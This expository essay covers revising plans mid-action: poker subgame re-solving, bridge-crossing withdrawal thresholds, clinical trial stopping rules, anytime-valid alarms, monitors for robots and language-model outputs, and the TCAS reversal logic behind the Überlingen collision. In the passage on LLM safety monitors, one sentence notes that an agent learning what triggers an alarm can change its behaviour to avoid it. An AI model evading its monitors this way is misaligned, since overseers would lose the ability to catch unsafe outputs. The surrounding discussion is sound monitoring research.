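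One player, the holder, sees how a coin has landed and either sells it or plays. If the holder sells, they gain 0.50 if the coin shows heads and lose 0.50 if it shows tails. If the holder plays, the other player guesses which side the coin shows. The holder wins 1 if the guess is wrong and loses 1 if it is right. The guesser does best by choosing heads 25 percent of the time. Playing is then worth as much to the holder as selling, whichever side the coin shows, and the holder gains nothing on average.

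If selling instead brings in 0.50 for tails and loses 0.50 for heads, the guesser should choose heads 75 percent of the time, although the rules and payoffs of the guessing stage haven't changed. The guessing stage is a subgame, a part of the game that starts from a particular point, and the guesser can't solve it without knowing what selling was worth.

With the original sale values, the guesser might have only a rough plan for the whole game, in which the holder plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. A coin in play then shows heads with probability 0.6. The guesser chooses heads half the time, chooses tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits the remaining quarter, which loses as much as a wrong guess. Against this plan, a holder who sells heads and plays tails gains 0.50 on average.

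When the holder plays, the guesser might try to improve on the plan by trusting the figure of 0.6 and always guessing heads. A holder who expects this will play only with tails and gain 0.75 on average, so the re-check leaves the guesser worse off than the old plan would have. Updating by Bayes' rule isn't enough here because the probabilities came from a strategy that the holder can change.

Brown and Sandholm build on earlier methods that avoid this by carrying over two values from the old plan: the most the holder could get against that plan with heads, which is 0, and with tails, which is 0.50. The new strategy must not let the holder get more in either case. This rules out always guessing heads, which would give a holder with tails 1. To keep the holder as far below both limits as possible, the guesser should guess heads five times in eight.

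The paper's own improvement also uses what the holder gave up. A holder who plays with heads has turned down a sale worth 0.50. The guesser can therefore let the value of playing with heads rise from 0 to 0.50 without making it better than selling, and can defend more strongly against tails. In this example, the guesser then chooses heads half the time.

| What the guesser does when the holder plays | Most the holder can gain on average |
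|---|---|
| Follows the old plan | 0.50 |
| Trusts the old probabilities and always guesses heads | 0.75 |
| Keeps to the old limits (heads 5/8 of the time) | 0.375 |
| Also allows for the missed sale (heads 1/2) | 0.25 |
| Solves the whole game again (heads 1/4) | 0 |

An agent that re-solves several parts of a game separately has to divide this allowance among them. If it uses the full 0.50 in each part, each re-check may look safe by itself, but together they could make playing more profitable than selling.

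In poker, the agent can repeat the process whenever the opponent makes a bet that the plan didn't include. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. Earlier programs rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest familiar one, for example by treating 101 as 100. Brown and Sandholm compared rounding with re-solving by measuring exploitability, which is how much more a perfect opponent could win against a strategy than against perfect play. In a simplified poker game where the plan lacked one of three bet sizes, rounding had an exploitability of 1,465 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. Re-solving reduced this to between 119 and 150, depending on the method.

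Trusting the old probabilities worked well in that test, with a result of 148, and in most of the others. But in one larger game it raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while the best of the other methods lowered it to 9. An agent could use this shortcut many times without trouble before it failed badly.

Replacing the limits with estimates of what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly usually gave the lowest exploitability. With estimates, the new strategy may be worse than the old one. For one version of the method, Brown and Sandholm prove that the new strategy's exploitability exceeds the best achievable in those subgames by at most twice the largest error in the estimates. This is useful because a poor strategy can still produce good estimates. A simplified version of one poker game, 0.02 percent of the full game's size, gave a strategy for one player that a perfect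 opponent could beat by 112. But its estimate of that opponent's expected winnings under perfect play was 35, close to the 37 that the researchers found by solving the full game.

Their program Libratus used these techniques in January 2017 to beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which no program had done before. It needed millions of processor hours of preparation. It re-solved the game only from the third of the four betting rounds onward, because each calculation had to run to the end of the game.

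*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) removed that requirement. Its program looks only a limited distance ahead and then lets the opponent choose among a few strategies, at most ten, for the rest of the game. If the program assumed only one strategy, it might choose a plan that the opponent could exploit by switching to a different one. The program beat two earlier leading programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

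The guarantees apply to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They don't apply to the bridge, where both drivers lose if they meet. But the lorry driver still needs to consider what the other driver could have done instead of entering, since a driver with no other route may enter on much weaker evidence that the bridge will be clear.

### When an old result is safe to reuse

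Before reusing a result, an agent should check which premises have changed since it did the calculation, including whether anyone has gained a new kind of move. It can keep every result that didn't depend on the changed premises. If nobody recorded what a result depended on, the agent has to recalculate the result.

A result that depended on a changed premise may still be usable if it was a bound, meaning a limit that holds across a range of situations. For example, Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectory allows for everything other drivers may legally do, so it remains safe when one of them makes an unlikely but legal turn. An estimate has no such margin, so the agent has to revise it. The bound must also err on the side of caution, since knowing only that a risk is at least 0.05 does not justify continuing.

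Suppose a second driver pulls up on the far bank at minute three. The lorry driver can keep the formula 10 − 110p, which depends only on the values of a clear crossing and a meeting. The loss of 3 for backing out also still applies, provided the bridge behind is still clear. But the estimate of 0.05 covered only one driver. If each of the two enters with probability 0.05, independently of the other, the risk p is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

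This new figure is also only an estimate, because the drivers may copy each other. But the risk can't exceed 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, however closely their choices are linked, unless the second driver's arrival has made one of them more likely to enter. At that risk, going on has an expected value of −1, which is better than losing 3 by backing out. The lorry driver can therefore continue without working out how the two drivers influence each other.

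## Deciding whether to continue, change course or withdraw

After a re-check, the agent has a new estimate of the risk and has to act on it. On the bridge, going on has an expected value of 10 − 110p, and backing out at minute t loses t. The two are equally good when

10 − 110p = −t, which gives p* = (10 + t) / 110.

The same evidence can justify withdrawing early in an action but continuing later. The lorry driver should back out if the risk is above p* and go on if it is below. This threshold is 0.118 at minute three and 0.173 at minute nine. Suppose something on the far bank raises the risk to 0.15, so that going on has an expected value of −6.5. The driver should then back out at minute three, when doing so loses 3, but go on at minute nine, when backing out would lose 9.

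For other actions, the threshold is

p* = (G + w) / (G + H),

where G is the gain from success, H the loss if the harm occurs, and w the withdrawal cost at that moment. If a meeting on the bridge were ten times as bad, a loss of 1,000, the threshold at minute three would fall to 0.013.

### Past effort and remaining costs

On the bridge, the threshold rises with time because the lorry has further to reverse, which makes withdrawing harder. The minutes already spent don't appear in the formula, since they are gone whether the driver goes on or backs out. A rising threshold is therefore different from the common mistake of continuing because of the time already spent.

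If the lorry had queued for an hour to get onto the bridge, the threshold at minute three would still be 0.118. If a side exit at minute nine let the lorry leave for a loss of 1, the threshold there would be 0.10 instead of 0.173, even though it had already driven for nine minutes. An agent should therefore record what it has already spent separately from what it would lose by withdrawing now.

The decision also depends on how much the agent still has to spend to finish. Hüyük, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *When to Make and Break Commitments?*, study an experimenter who pays for every step of a clinical trial but receives a reward only if the trial finishes and succeeds. Stopping early is free. In one of their examples, each of 18 steps costs 1 and success brings 50. After three steps, 15 remain, so committing to all of them makes sense only if the chance of success is above 15/50,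 or 30 percent. After 16 steps, the chance only has to be above 4 percent.

### Continuing in order to learn

The experimenter can also run one more step, look at the result and stop then. Both of these thresholds leave out that option because they treat the decision as final. Hüyük and colleagues prove that, under the best rule, the experimenter continues whenever a full commitment would be worthwhile, and sometimes when it would not, because the next results may show whether the trial is really failing. This extra reason to continue disappears by the last decision, because the experimenter can learn nothing more before the end.

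On the bridge, it makes a large difference. Suppose the headlights have come on at minute three, so the risk is 0.24, and the driver opposite will have clearly decided by minute eight. A lorry driver who goes on until then and decides afterwards can expect

0.76 × 10 − 0.24 × 8 = 5.68.

Backing out at once brings −3, and going on regardless brings −16.4. Going on until minute eight is better than backing out at once if the lorry driver, looking then, would notice an entering vehicle at least 61 percent of the time. The simple threshold p* is therefore right only if the agent expects to learn nothing useful while it can still withdraw. An agent that continues in order to learn must also be sure that it will still be able to withdraw.

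Hüyük and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for trials in which a treatment may work for all patients, for one of two groups or for nobody. The algorithm abandons the current trial only if it is at least 80 percent sure that a trial on a smaller group, or no trial at all, would be better. They compared it with four other policies in 1,000 simulated cases, repeated five times:

| Policy | Average net gain | Trials that paid off |
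|---|---|---|
| Abandon only when 80 percent sure | 172 | 52% |
| Same rule, but can only stop, not switch groups | 150 | 45% |
| Reconsider once, halfway through | 107 | 53% |
| Abandon as soon as an alternative looks better on average | 33 | 11% |
| Always run to the end | −39 | 56% |

The policy of abandoning a trial as soon as an alternative looked better led to mistaken withdrawals because of chance results from the first few patients. In the cases that ended with a loss, the trial was abandoned after three patients on average.

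The new algorithm did best overall, but other policies beat it in some situations. When the original trial was the right one, always running it to the end gained 389, compared with 343 for the new algorithm. When no trial was worth running, the hasty policy lost 3 and the new algorithm lost 40. The algorithm's starting assumptions about how effective treatments usually are were also correct, because the researchers drew the simulated treatments from the same distribution. And patients don't change how they respond to a drug because the experimenter seems likely to stop, whereas another driver may well react when a lorry driver hesitates.

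### Slowing down

Sometimes the exit will close before the other agent's choice becomes clear. Suppose the bridge bends just after minute three and the lorry can't reverse round the bend. The driver can stop before it and wait until the driver opposite has clearly decided, but the delay loses 6. Then the lorry either goes on, for a gain of 10, or backs out, for a loss of 3. Waiting is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 3p − 6 = 4 − 13p.

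The best choice now depends on how much the lorry driver has seen:

| What the lorry driver has seen | Risk | Go on | Stop and wait | Back out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05 | **4.5** | 3.35 | −3 |
| Headlights | 0.24 | −16.4 | **0.88** | −3 |
| Headlights, then rolling forward | 0.612 | −57.3 | −3.96 | **−3** |

Waiting is best when the risk is between 0.062 and 0.538. Below that range, the delay loses more than the information is worth. Above it, the lorry will probably have to back out anyway.

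Others can see an agent slow down and may react to it. If the driver opposite takes the stationary lorry as an invitation and the risk rises from 0.24 to 0.6, waiting is worth −3.8, and the lorry driver would have done better to back out. Before choosing to wait, the agent should estimate what the risk will be once others have seen it stop.

### Alarms under repeated checking

The threshold depends on a starting probability, likelihoods, gains and losses. If an agent doesn't trust those figures, or wants to know whether they still hold, it can test whether what it observes is compatible with all being well. But repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A 5 percent chance of a false alarm is reasonable for a single test, but over ten independent tests the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Cutting the chance per test to 0.5 percent brings the total back under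 5 percent, but only if the agent knows in advance that there will be ten tests.

An e-process avoids this. It is a running measure of evidence against the hypothesis that all is well. It starts at 1, never falls below zero and, if all is well, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the agent stops looking. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 pound and, if all is well, can't expect to profit from any bet. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 pounds, the chance of getting there multiplied by 20 can't exceed the original pound, so that chance is at most 5 percent. An alarm that sounds only at 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever sounding falsely, however often the agent checks. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

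In the bridge example, the hypothesis that all is well is that the driver opposite means to wait, and the product of the likelihood ratios is an e-process for it. If that driver does mean to wait, the ratio for the headlights is 6 with probability 0.15 and 0.1/0.85 with probability 0.85, so its average is exactly 1. The e-process is 6 after the headlights come on and 30 after the vehicle rolls forward, so the alarm sounds only at the second event. Under the threshold rule, a lorry driver who expects to learn nothing more withdraws at the first event, because the risk is already 0.24. At minute three, an e-process value of 2.5 is enough to raise the risk from 0.05 to the withdrawal threshold.

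The alarm can also sound too early. If the starting risk were 0.001, a reading of 20 would raise it only to 0.02, well below the point at which the lorry should back out.

The rules differ because they protect different things:

| | Withdrawal threshold | Alarm at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | The average result of this action | Safe runs from interruption: at most 5 percent have a false alarm |
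| Needs | A starting probability, likelihoods, gains and losses | A correct description of what happens when all is well |
| Doesn't guarantee | A low rate of false alarms | An alarm before the harm |

A lorry driver who backs out whenever the headlights come on will back out unnecessarily for 15 percent of the drivers who would have waited. Backing out is still the better policy on these figures, because an unnecessary withdrawal is 13 worse than a clear crossing, while a meeting is 97 worse than backing out.

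An agent that trusts its figures should use the threshold to decide what to do about the action in progress. The alarm is more useful for checking whether those figures are still reliable, and for monitoring thousands of runs, where people would soon ignore frequent false alarms. An agent can use both, but it should not wait for the alarm if it has already reached the threshold for withdrawing.

### What running alarms have achieved

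*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets to test whether a model of the world is still correct. In the paper's example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells. According to the model, each move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips the other way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves in that direction succeed with probability 0.95.

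When the agent moves right, the monitor can place a bet that multiplies its wealth by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if the agent slips. At the highest success probability the model allows, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, which is below 1, so the bet is fair. With the wind blowing, wealth grows by about 4.5 percent a step and reaches 20 after about 67 steps. A bolder bet that multiplies wealth by 1.18 after a success and by 0 after a slip has a higher average payoff in the wind, but a single slip wipes out all the evidence collected so far.

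How soon the alarm sounds also depends on what information the monitor uses. In a version where the agent mostly moves left, a monitor built with knowledge of the wind needed about 130 steps. One that had to learn the right bets from the agent's position needed 350, and one that learned about every cell and move separately needed 2,100. A monitor that used only the probability the model had assigned to each outcome needed 1,200, and it can't detect the wind at all if the agent moves left and right equally often, because the errors cancel out.

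Kurečka and colleagues ran 925 test cases with up to 10,000 steps per run. In the 148 cases where the model was correct, every monitor stayed below the 5 percent limit on false alarms. Where the model was wrong, their general-purpose monitor missed 5 percent of the runs in which an ideal monitor sounded the alarm, while two earlier designs missed 16 and 22 percent. The guarantee allows probabilities to change from step to step and to depend on everything that has happened so far, which suits settings with other agents. But it requires a finite number of possible states and a model that gives a range of probabilities for each next step, and few agents have such a model of the strangers around them.

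An alarm that is statistically sound can still come too late. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested alarms on a robot arm doing tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Their monitor watches a danger score that should not rise on average if the robot's safety guarantee still holds. The researchers introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand. Stopping the arm when the alarm sounded cut the share of faulty runs in which it left its safe area from 46 to 11 percent. In some of the remaining runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to sound the alarm.

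To get this result, Cao and colleagues made the alarm more sensitive early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 percent. No fault-free run set off an alarm. With the ordinary limit of 10 percent, 22 percent of the faulty runs still became unsafe. Cao and colleagues also prove that an alarm level that varies on a fixed schedule can't drop below the ordinary one at any step without weakening the guarantee.

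The alarm sounds when the safety guarantee no longer holds, but it does not predict an accident. In one simulated system, it correctly sounded in 47 percent of runs, but none became unsafe, so stopping prevented no harm. Stopping the robot arm also didn't help it complete its task. Until the researchers corrected the robot's control policy, only 6 percent of the faulty runs completed the task with the alarm and 7 percent without it.

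For language models, a simpler alarm may be enough. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) have a second model score the output while the first is writing, and stop the first model as soon as the score falls below a fixed limit. They set this limit using past outputs labelled safe or unsafe, so that only a chosen share of the safe ones would be stopped. Repeated checking doesn't push the share above that level, because it already counts every safe output whose score fell below the limit at any point.

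Tests of the method used mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. It caught roughly as many bad outputs as monitors based on e-processes, although the ranking varied between tests, and it caught them earlier. In the mathematical test, it typically flagged a wrong solution about halfway through. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of alarm. With false alarms limited to about 30 percent, scores from a model trained to check mathematical steps allowed the alarm to catch over 90 percent of wrong solutions, compared with about half when the score was the confidence of the model that wrote the solution.

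The guarantee holds only if new outputs resemble the labelled ones, as if they had all been shuffled together. This condition may fail when other agents are involved, because an agent that learns what triggers the alarm can change its behaviour to avoid it.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply a similar method to agents that look up documents and use tools. Checking only the final answer can miss an earlier mistake, so they combine the risk scores of all the steps:

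risk of the run = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × … × (1 − Sₙ).

Three steps that each score 0.05 have a combined score of 0.14. The system accepts a run only if the combined score is below a limit it sets from past runs. In a test with deliberately worse document retrieval and harder tool tasks, the target was a risk of at most 0.08. Checking only the final answer gave a risk of 0.355. Checking the whole run gave 0.055, but the system also stopped 86 percent of the tasks.

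The 0.055 is less reassuring than it looks because Opoku and Banahene define it as the share of all runs that the system accepted and that then failed, so every run the system stops counts as a success. If it accepted only 13.6 percent of runs and 5.5 percent of all runs were accepted failures, about 40 percent of the accepted runs failed. Anyone using such a system also needs the failure rate among accepted runs. The test used simple deterministic tools instead of a commercial language model. Opoku and Banahene prove that an e-process alarm could stop a run partway, but they don't test that alarm separately.

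### Switching back and forth

An agent that compares every new estimate with a single threshold may keep reversing its decision. If the true risk is exactly at the threshold and each estimate is equally likely to be slightly too high or too low, the agent will reverse its decision 4.5 times on average over ten estimates, even though the risk has not changed.

The remedy is to leave a gap between the risk level for stopping and the level for resuming, as thermostats do with temperature. The size of the gap can be based on the loss from each change of direction. Suppose the lorry is at about minute three and each change loses 2. Going on is better than backing out by 13 − 110p, where p is the risk, so a change is worthwhile only if the other direction is better by more than 2. The lorry should start backing out when the risk rises above 15/110, or 0.136, and go forward again when it falls below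 11/110, or 0.100. Between these levels, it should continue in its current direction.

Here is what happens with eight successive estimates, ignoring the small change in the threshold as the lorry moves:

| Estimated risk | Single threshold (0.118) | Gap (0.100 to 0.136) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Forward | Forward |
| 0.13 | Back | Forward |
| 0.11 | Forward | Forward |
| 0.13 | Back | Forward |
| 0.15 | Back | Back |
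| 0.13 | Back | Back |
| 0.11 | Forward | Back |
| 0.09 | Forward | Forward |

The agent changes direction four times with the single threshold, for a loss of 8, and twice with the gap. If the estimates are very noisy, the gap should be wider, because the agent may soon have to undo any change it makes.

A symmetrical gap makes the agent slower to stop as well as slower to resume. If the possible harm is serious or the estimate of it is doubtful, it is safer to leave the stopping threshold at 0.118 and lower only the resuming threshold, to 0.082. The lorry would then back out at the second estimate and keep backing. It would give up some crossings that would have gone well, but it would never continue at a risk above the original threshold.

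Unlike a cooldown, a gap doesn't delay the response to a sudden large rise in risk, which crosses it at once.

Hüyük and colleagues' rule for clinical trials, which requires 80 percent certainty before a switch, has a similar effect, but only in one direction. Their algorithm can move to a smaller group of patients or stop altogether, but it cannot go back.

### Rejecting the original plan without a surprise

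So far, the agent has changed its mind because of new evidence, noise or a change in what it would lose by withdrawing. It may also reject its plan because of how it measures risk, even when everything happens as it expected.

Many cautious decision-makers look at the average loss in the worst cases, which financiers call expected shortfall. Suppose an agent planning a crossing wants to minimise its average loss in the worst fifth of cases. Another driver appears on 50 of every 100 trips. If nobody appears, the agent loses nothing. If a driver appears and the agent continues, it loses 10 units on 10 of those 50 trips and 1 unit on the other 40. If it backs out instead, it always loses 6 units.

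Before setting out, the agent compares its plans by their average loss over the worst 20 of 100 possible trips. If it plans to continue when a driver appears, these are the 10 trips with a loss of 10 and 10 trips with a loss of 1, for an average of 5.5. If it plans to back out, the average is 6, so it plans to continue. When a driver does appear, only 50 of the 100 trips are still possible, and the worst fifth of them are the 10 with a loss of 10. The average loss is now 10 for continuing and still 6 for backing out, so the agent backs out.

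| Measure of loss | Before starting: continue / back out | After a driver appears: continue / back out |
|---|---|---|
| Average | **1.4** / 3 | **2.8** / 6 |
| Average of the worst fifth | **5.5** / 6 | 10 / **6** |
| Worst case | 10 / **6** | 10 / **6** |

The agent's plan already allowed for the other driver's appearance, so seeing the driver gives it no reason to regret the plan. Its measure has become stricter because a fifth of the remaining trips is a smaller and worse group than a fifth of all trips. Economists call such a measure time-inconsistent. The average and the worst case don't have this problem here, and Liu (2026) notes in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* that they are the only two kinds of risk measure that never have it without special constructions.

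An agent that ignores the inconsistency can end up following a policy it would have rejected at the start. Suppose it could take a detour that always loses 5.8. It chooses the bridge because its original plan scores 5.5, which is better than 5.8, but it backs out when a driver appears, and so follows a policy that scores 6. To avoid this, it can predict at the start how it will judge the situation later and take the detour, or it can bind itself to the original plan, if it has a way to do so.

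Liu explores another solution, in which players revise their attitude to risk when they receive private information, so that it fits the evaluation they made at the start. In this example, the agent would look back at the worst 20 trips in its original plan, all of which involved a driver appearing. Once a driver appears, it should therefore still average over those 20 trips, which are now the worst two fifths of the remaining 50. Continuing again scores 5.5 against 6, so the agent keeps to its plan.

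In a game, each player's revised attitude depends on the strategies the players had in mind at the start. Liu proves that an equilibrium exists both before the players receive their information and after they have revised their attitudes. If the players base their revisions on a set of strategies that is an equilibrium afterwards, it was also an equilibrium at the start. The reverse holds only under an extra condition on how the players rank strategies. Without revision, the two equilibria can differ, so players may abandon a plan that suited them all beforehand once they learn something.

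The theory assumes that all players know each other's attitudes to risk and agree on the starting probabilities, which is unlikely among strangers on a bridge. The players also receive their information before they act, so the model doesn't cover cases where withdrawing gets worse as the action goes on. For a single agent whose designers can choose the risk measure, it is simpler to use the average loss and assign a large enough loss to serious harm, or to set a limit on the worst case.

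## When both sides revise at once: aircraft collision avoidance

When two airliners are about to collide, both may have to change course within seconds, and the right move for each depends on what the other does. If both climb or both descend, they may still collide. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) addresses this by coordinating opposite moves for the two aircraft by radio. The United States has required it on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993. In both a near miss over Japan in 2001 and a collision over Germany in 2002, one crew did the opposite of what TCAS had instructed.

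### How two aircraft agree on opposite moves

TCAS II, the version that gives pilots instructions, sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The replies contain each aircraft's altitude, and the delay before a reply shows how far away it is. The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, explains the rules in a booklet on version 7.1 of the system. The main trigger is the time left until the aircraft are closest:

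time left = distance / closing speed.

Before the collision in Germany, the distance between the aircraft fell from 11.97 to 7.11 nautical miles in 24 seconds, a rate of 0.2025 nautical miles a second. At that rate, they had 35 seconds left. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS warns the crew of traffic when 48 seconds are left and issues an instruction at 35, if the aircraft are also close in height or soon will be. When one aircraft is only slowly catching up with another, the time left may stay long until they are very near, so TCAS also alerts the crew when the distance falls below a set minimum.

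The TCAS unit chooses between climbing and descending by predicting where each would lead. It assumes that the pilot will respond within five seconds, accelerate at a quarter of the force of gravity and settle at 1,500 feet a minute. Over 35 seconds, the aircraft would climb or descend about 710 feet. The unit picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough distance (600 feet at this height) without doing so.

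Once a unit has chosen a direction, it sends the other aircraft a message every second that restricts that aircraft to the opposite direction. Usually one unit detects the danger slightly earlier, and the other then chooses the opposite direction. If both choose at the same moment, they may pick the same direction. If they do, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher unique numeric address switches.

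The tie-break works because it treats the two aircraft differently. If both switched after a clash, they would clash again, like two drivers who meet on the bridge, both back off, then both come forward. If each chose at random, they would still clash half the time. With the address rule, exactly one switches, and neither pilot has to know there was a tie.

### When the other aircraft does something else

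The calculation allows for a crew that fails to respond. If one aircraft stays level, the other can still gain about 700 feet of separation. But a crew that moves the wrong way can cancel the whole gain. Pek and Althoff's car plans for any legal move by other drivers, whereas TCAS depends on the other crew not moving against its instruction.

The unit therefore repeats its prediction throughout the encounter. If the predicted distance at the closest point is too small, it can strengthen the instruction, for example from "descend" to "increase descent", which calls for 2,500 feet a minute. The units don't coordinate this step because the direction stays the same. A unit can also reverse the instruction between climb and descend. Version 7.0 was the first to allow this when both aircraft had TCAS.

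Reversals are risky because both aircraft might switch together. Under the FAA's rules, only the aircraft with the lower address can start one, and the other then switches to match. The units can make only one such reversal per encounter in response to a change in the aircraft's paths. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German inquiry into the 2002 collision, lists four further conditions in version 7.0:

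- The new direction must lead to a larger vertical distance at the closest point than the old one, and to more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction.
- At least 9 seconds must have passed since the first instruction.
- At least 4 seconds must remain.

According to the BFU, the conditions are meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust the system less. They serve the same purpose as the gap that stops a single agent from switching back and forth. The last condition is close to a point of no return. A pilot who takes the expected 2.5 seconds to respond to a reversal has 1.5 seconds left, enough to move the aircraft about 13 feet.

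### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona at 36,000 feet. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north at the same height. One controller in Zurich was handling both, along with a delayed Airbus on a different screen and radio frequency. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alarm that would have warned of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to telephone Zurich eleven times, but couldn't get through.

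The times below come from the BFU's reconstruction and are in Universal Time.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts to tell the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts down; TCAS issues "climb, climb" | TCAS issues "descend, descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | Captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
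| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out the climb instruction; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:02 | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend, then reports traffic on the right; the Boeing is on the left | |
| 21:35:05 | Pilot pushes forward again; the descent steepens to over 2,000 feet a minute | |
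| 21:35:10 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb"; the copilot points it out again | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. For about six seconds, from 21:34:59, the Tupolev's crew seems to have been undecided, and the controller's second order came during this time. An instruction to climb implied that the other aircraft, if it had TCAS, had probably been told to descend. The BFU notes that the decision to keep descending didn't take this into account, although the navigator remarked, "It is going to pass beneath us!"

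The controller could not have known any of this in time. TCAS didn't send its instructions to the ground, and the radar picture changed only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing at 35,900 feet, which was within normal tolerance. The Boeing's descent became visible at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned to the Airbus. The Airbus's call overlapped with the Boeing crew's report.

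The TCAS units had better data. By 21:35:04, the Tupolev's unit had recorded its own aircraft descending at over 1,000 feet a minute while it was instructing the crew to climb. It also received the Boeing's altitude and the direction of the Boeing's instruction. It had no information about the controller's order, but it could detect the crew's descent without it.

Even so, no reversal came. The BFU concludes that the conditions for one were not met, and the unmet condition was probably the 100-foot requirement. The Boeing was 25 to 50 feet lower at first, so it was instructed to descend. The Tupolev started down sooner, and adding up the recorded descent rates suggests that it was roughly 70 to 95 feet below the Boeing by 21:35:16, though the recorded rates lag behind the real ones. If the estimate is about right, the aircraft came close to meeting the condition before the Boeing, following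 the order to "increase descent", descended faster and closed the gap again.

The Tupolev had the lower address, so only its unit could have started a reversal. A reversal would have suited the situation well, since the Tupolev's crew could have kept descending as they wanted, and the Boeing's crew, who were following their unit's instructions, would have climbed.

### Which instruction takes precedence

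The BFU found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. It also found that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Safe | Safe, about 700 feet apart |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collision | Safe |

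The top right result assumes that the Tupolev's pilot responds as the design of TCAS assumes. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. The two TCAS units had compatible rules and a way to break ties, and they issued opposite instructions in the same second. But the crews had no shared rule about which to follow when TCAS and the controller gave conflicting instructions.

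The pilots relied on documents that contradicted each other. The Boeing operator's manual said never to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's flight manual said the most important ways to avoid collisions were to follow controllers' instructions correctly and look out of the window, and it described TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow its instructions. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement, though an annex concerned mainly with technical specifications did warn against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction. The BFU named these contradictions as a systemic cause of the accident.

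Almost the same thing had happened in Japan seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller meant to tell a Japan Airlines DC-10 to descend but gave the order to a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 instead. TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The supervisor then ordered "957" to climb, but neither aircraft had that flight number. The 747's crew made a violent evasive manoeuvre that injured 100 people, and the two aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, passed about 135 metres apart.

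Crews can't count on sight as a fallback. The Japanese crew could judge the danger by eye in daylight, but at Überlingen the night was dark, and the BFU concluded that neither crew could have estimated the other aircraft's path from its lights until it was too late.

In a report published in July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision, the Japanese investigators called for TCAS to take clear precedence over controllers' orders. The BFU made a similar recommendation that October, and the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003. Pilots now follow TCAS if it conflicts with a controller's order, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

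It makes sense for crews to follow TCAS over the controller in these few seconds because it updates its prediction every second and has received the other aircraft's chosen direction, which the controller may not know. Outside such an emergency, the controller has a wider view, which includes aircraft that TCAS can't detect because they have no working transponder. But crews don't always follow the rule. In 2011, the crew of a business jet over Switzerland began to climb as TCAS instructed, then obeyed a controller who told them to descend. TCAS reversed its instructions to both aircraft after the jet had become the lower of the two.

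### Changing the reversal rule

Before version 7.0 went into service, Chludzinski (1999) examined about two million simulated encounters between aircraft with TCAS, based on recorded flights, partly to test whether coordinated reversals worked well. But one weakness was found only in service. If two aircraft at nearly the same height climb or descend at similar speeds, the system may reverse late or never (AeroSafety World, 2008).

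Version 7.1, whose standard dates from June 2008, relaxes the conditions for reversing an instruction in such a chase. It also checks whether the aircraft is moving against its own instruction, so a crew's disobedience can lead to a reversal. European specialists had developed an earlier form of the change before Überlingen. When they simulated the accident with it, TCAS reversed the instructions, and the aircraft passed safely as long as the Boeing's crew complied.

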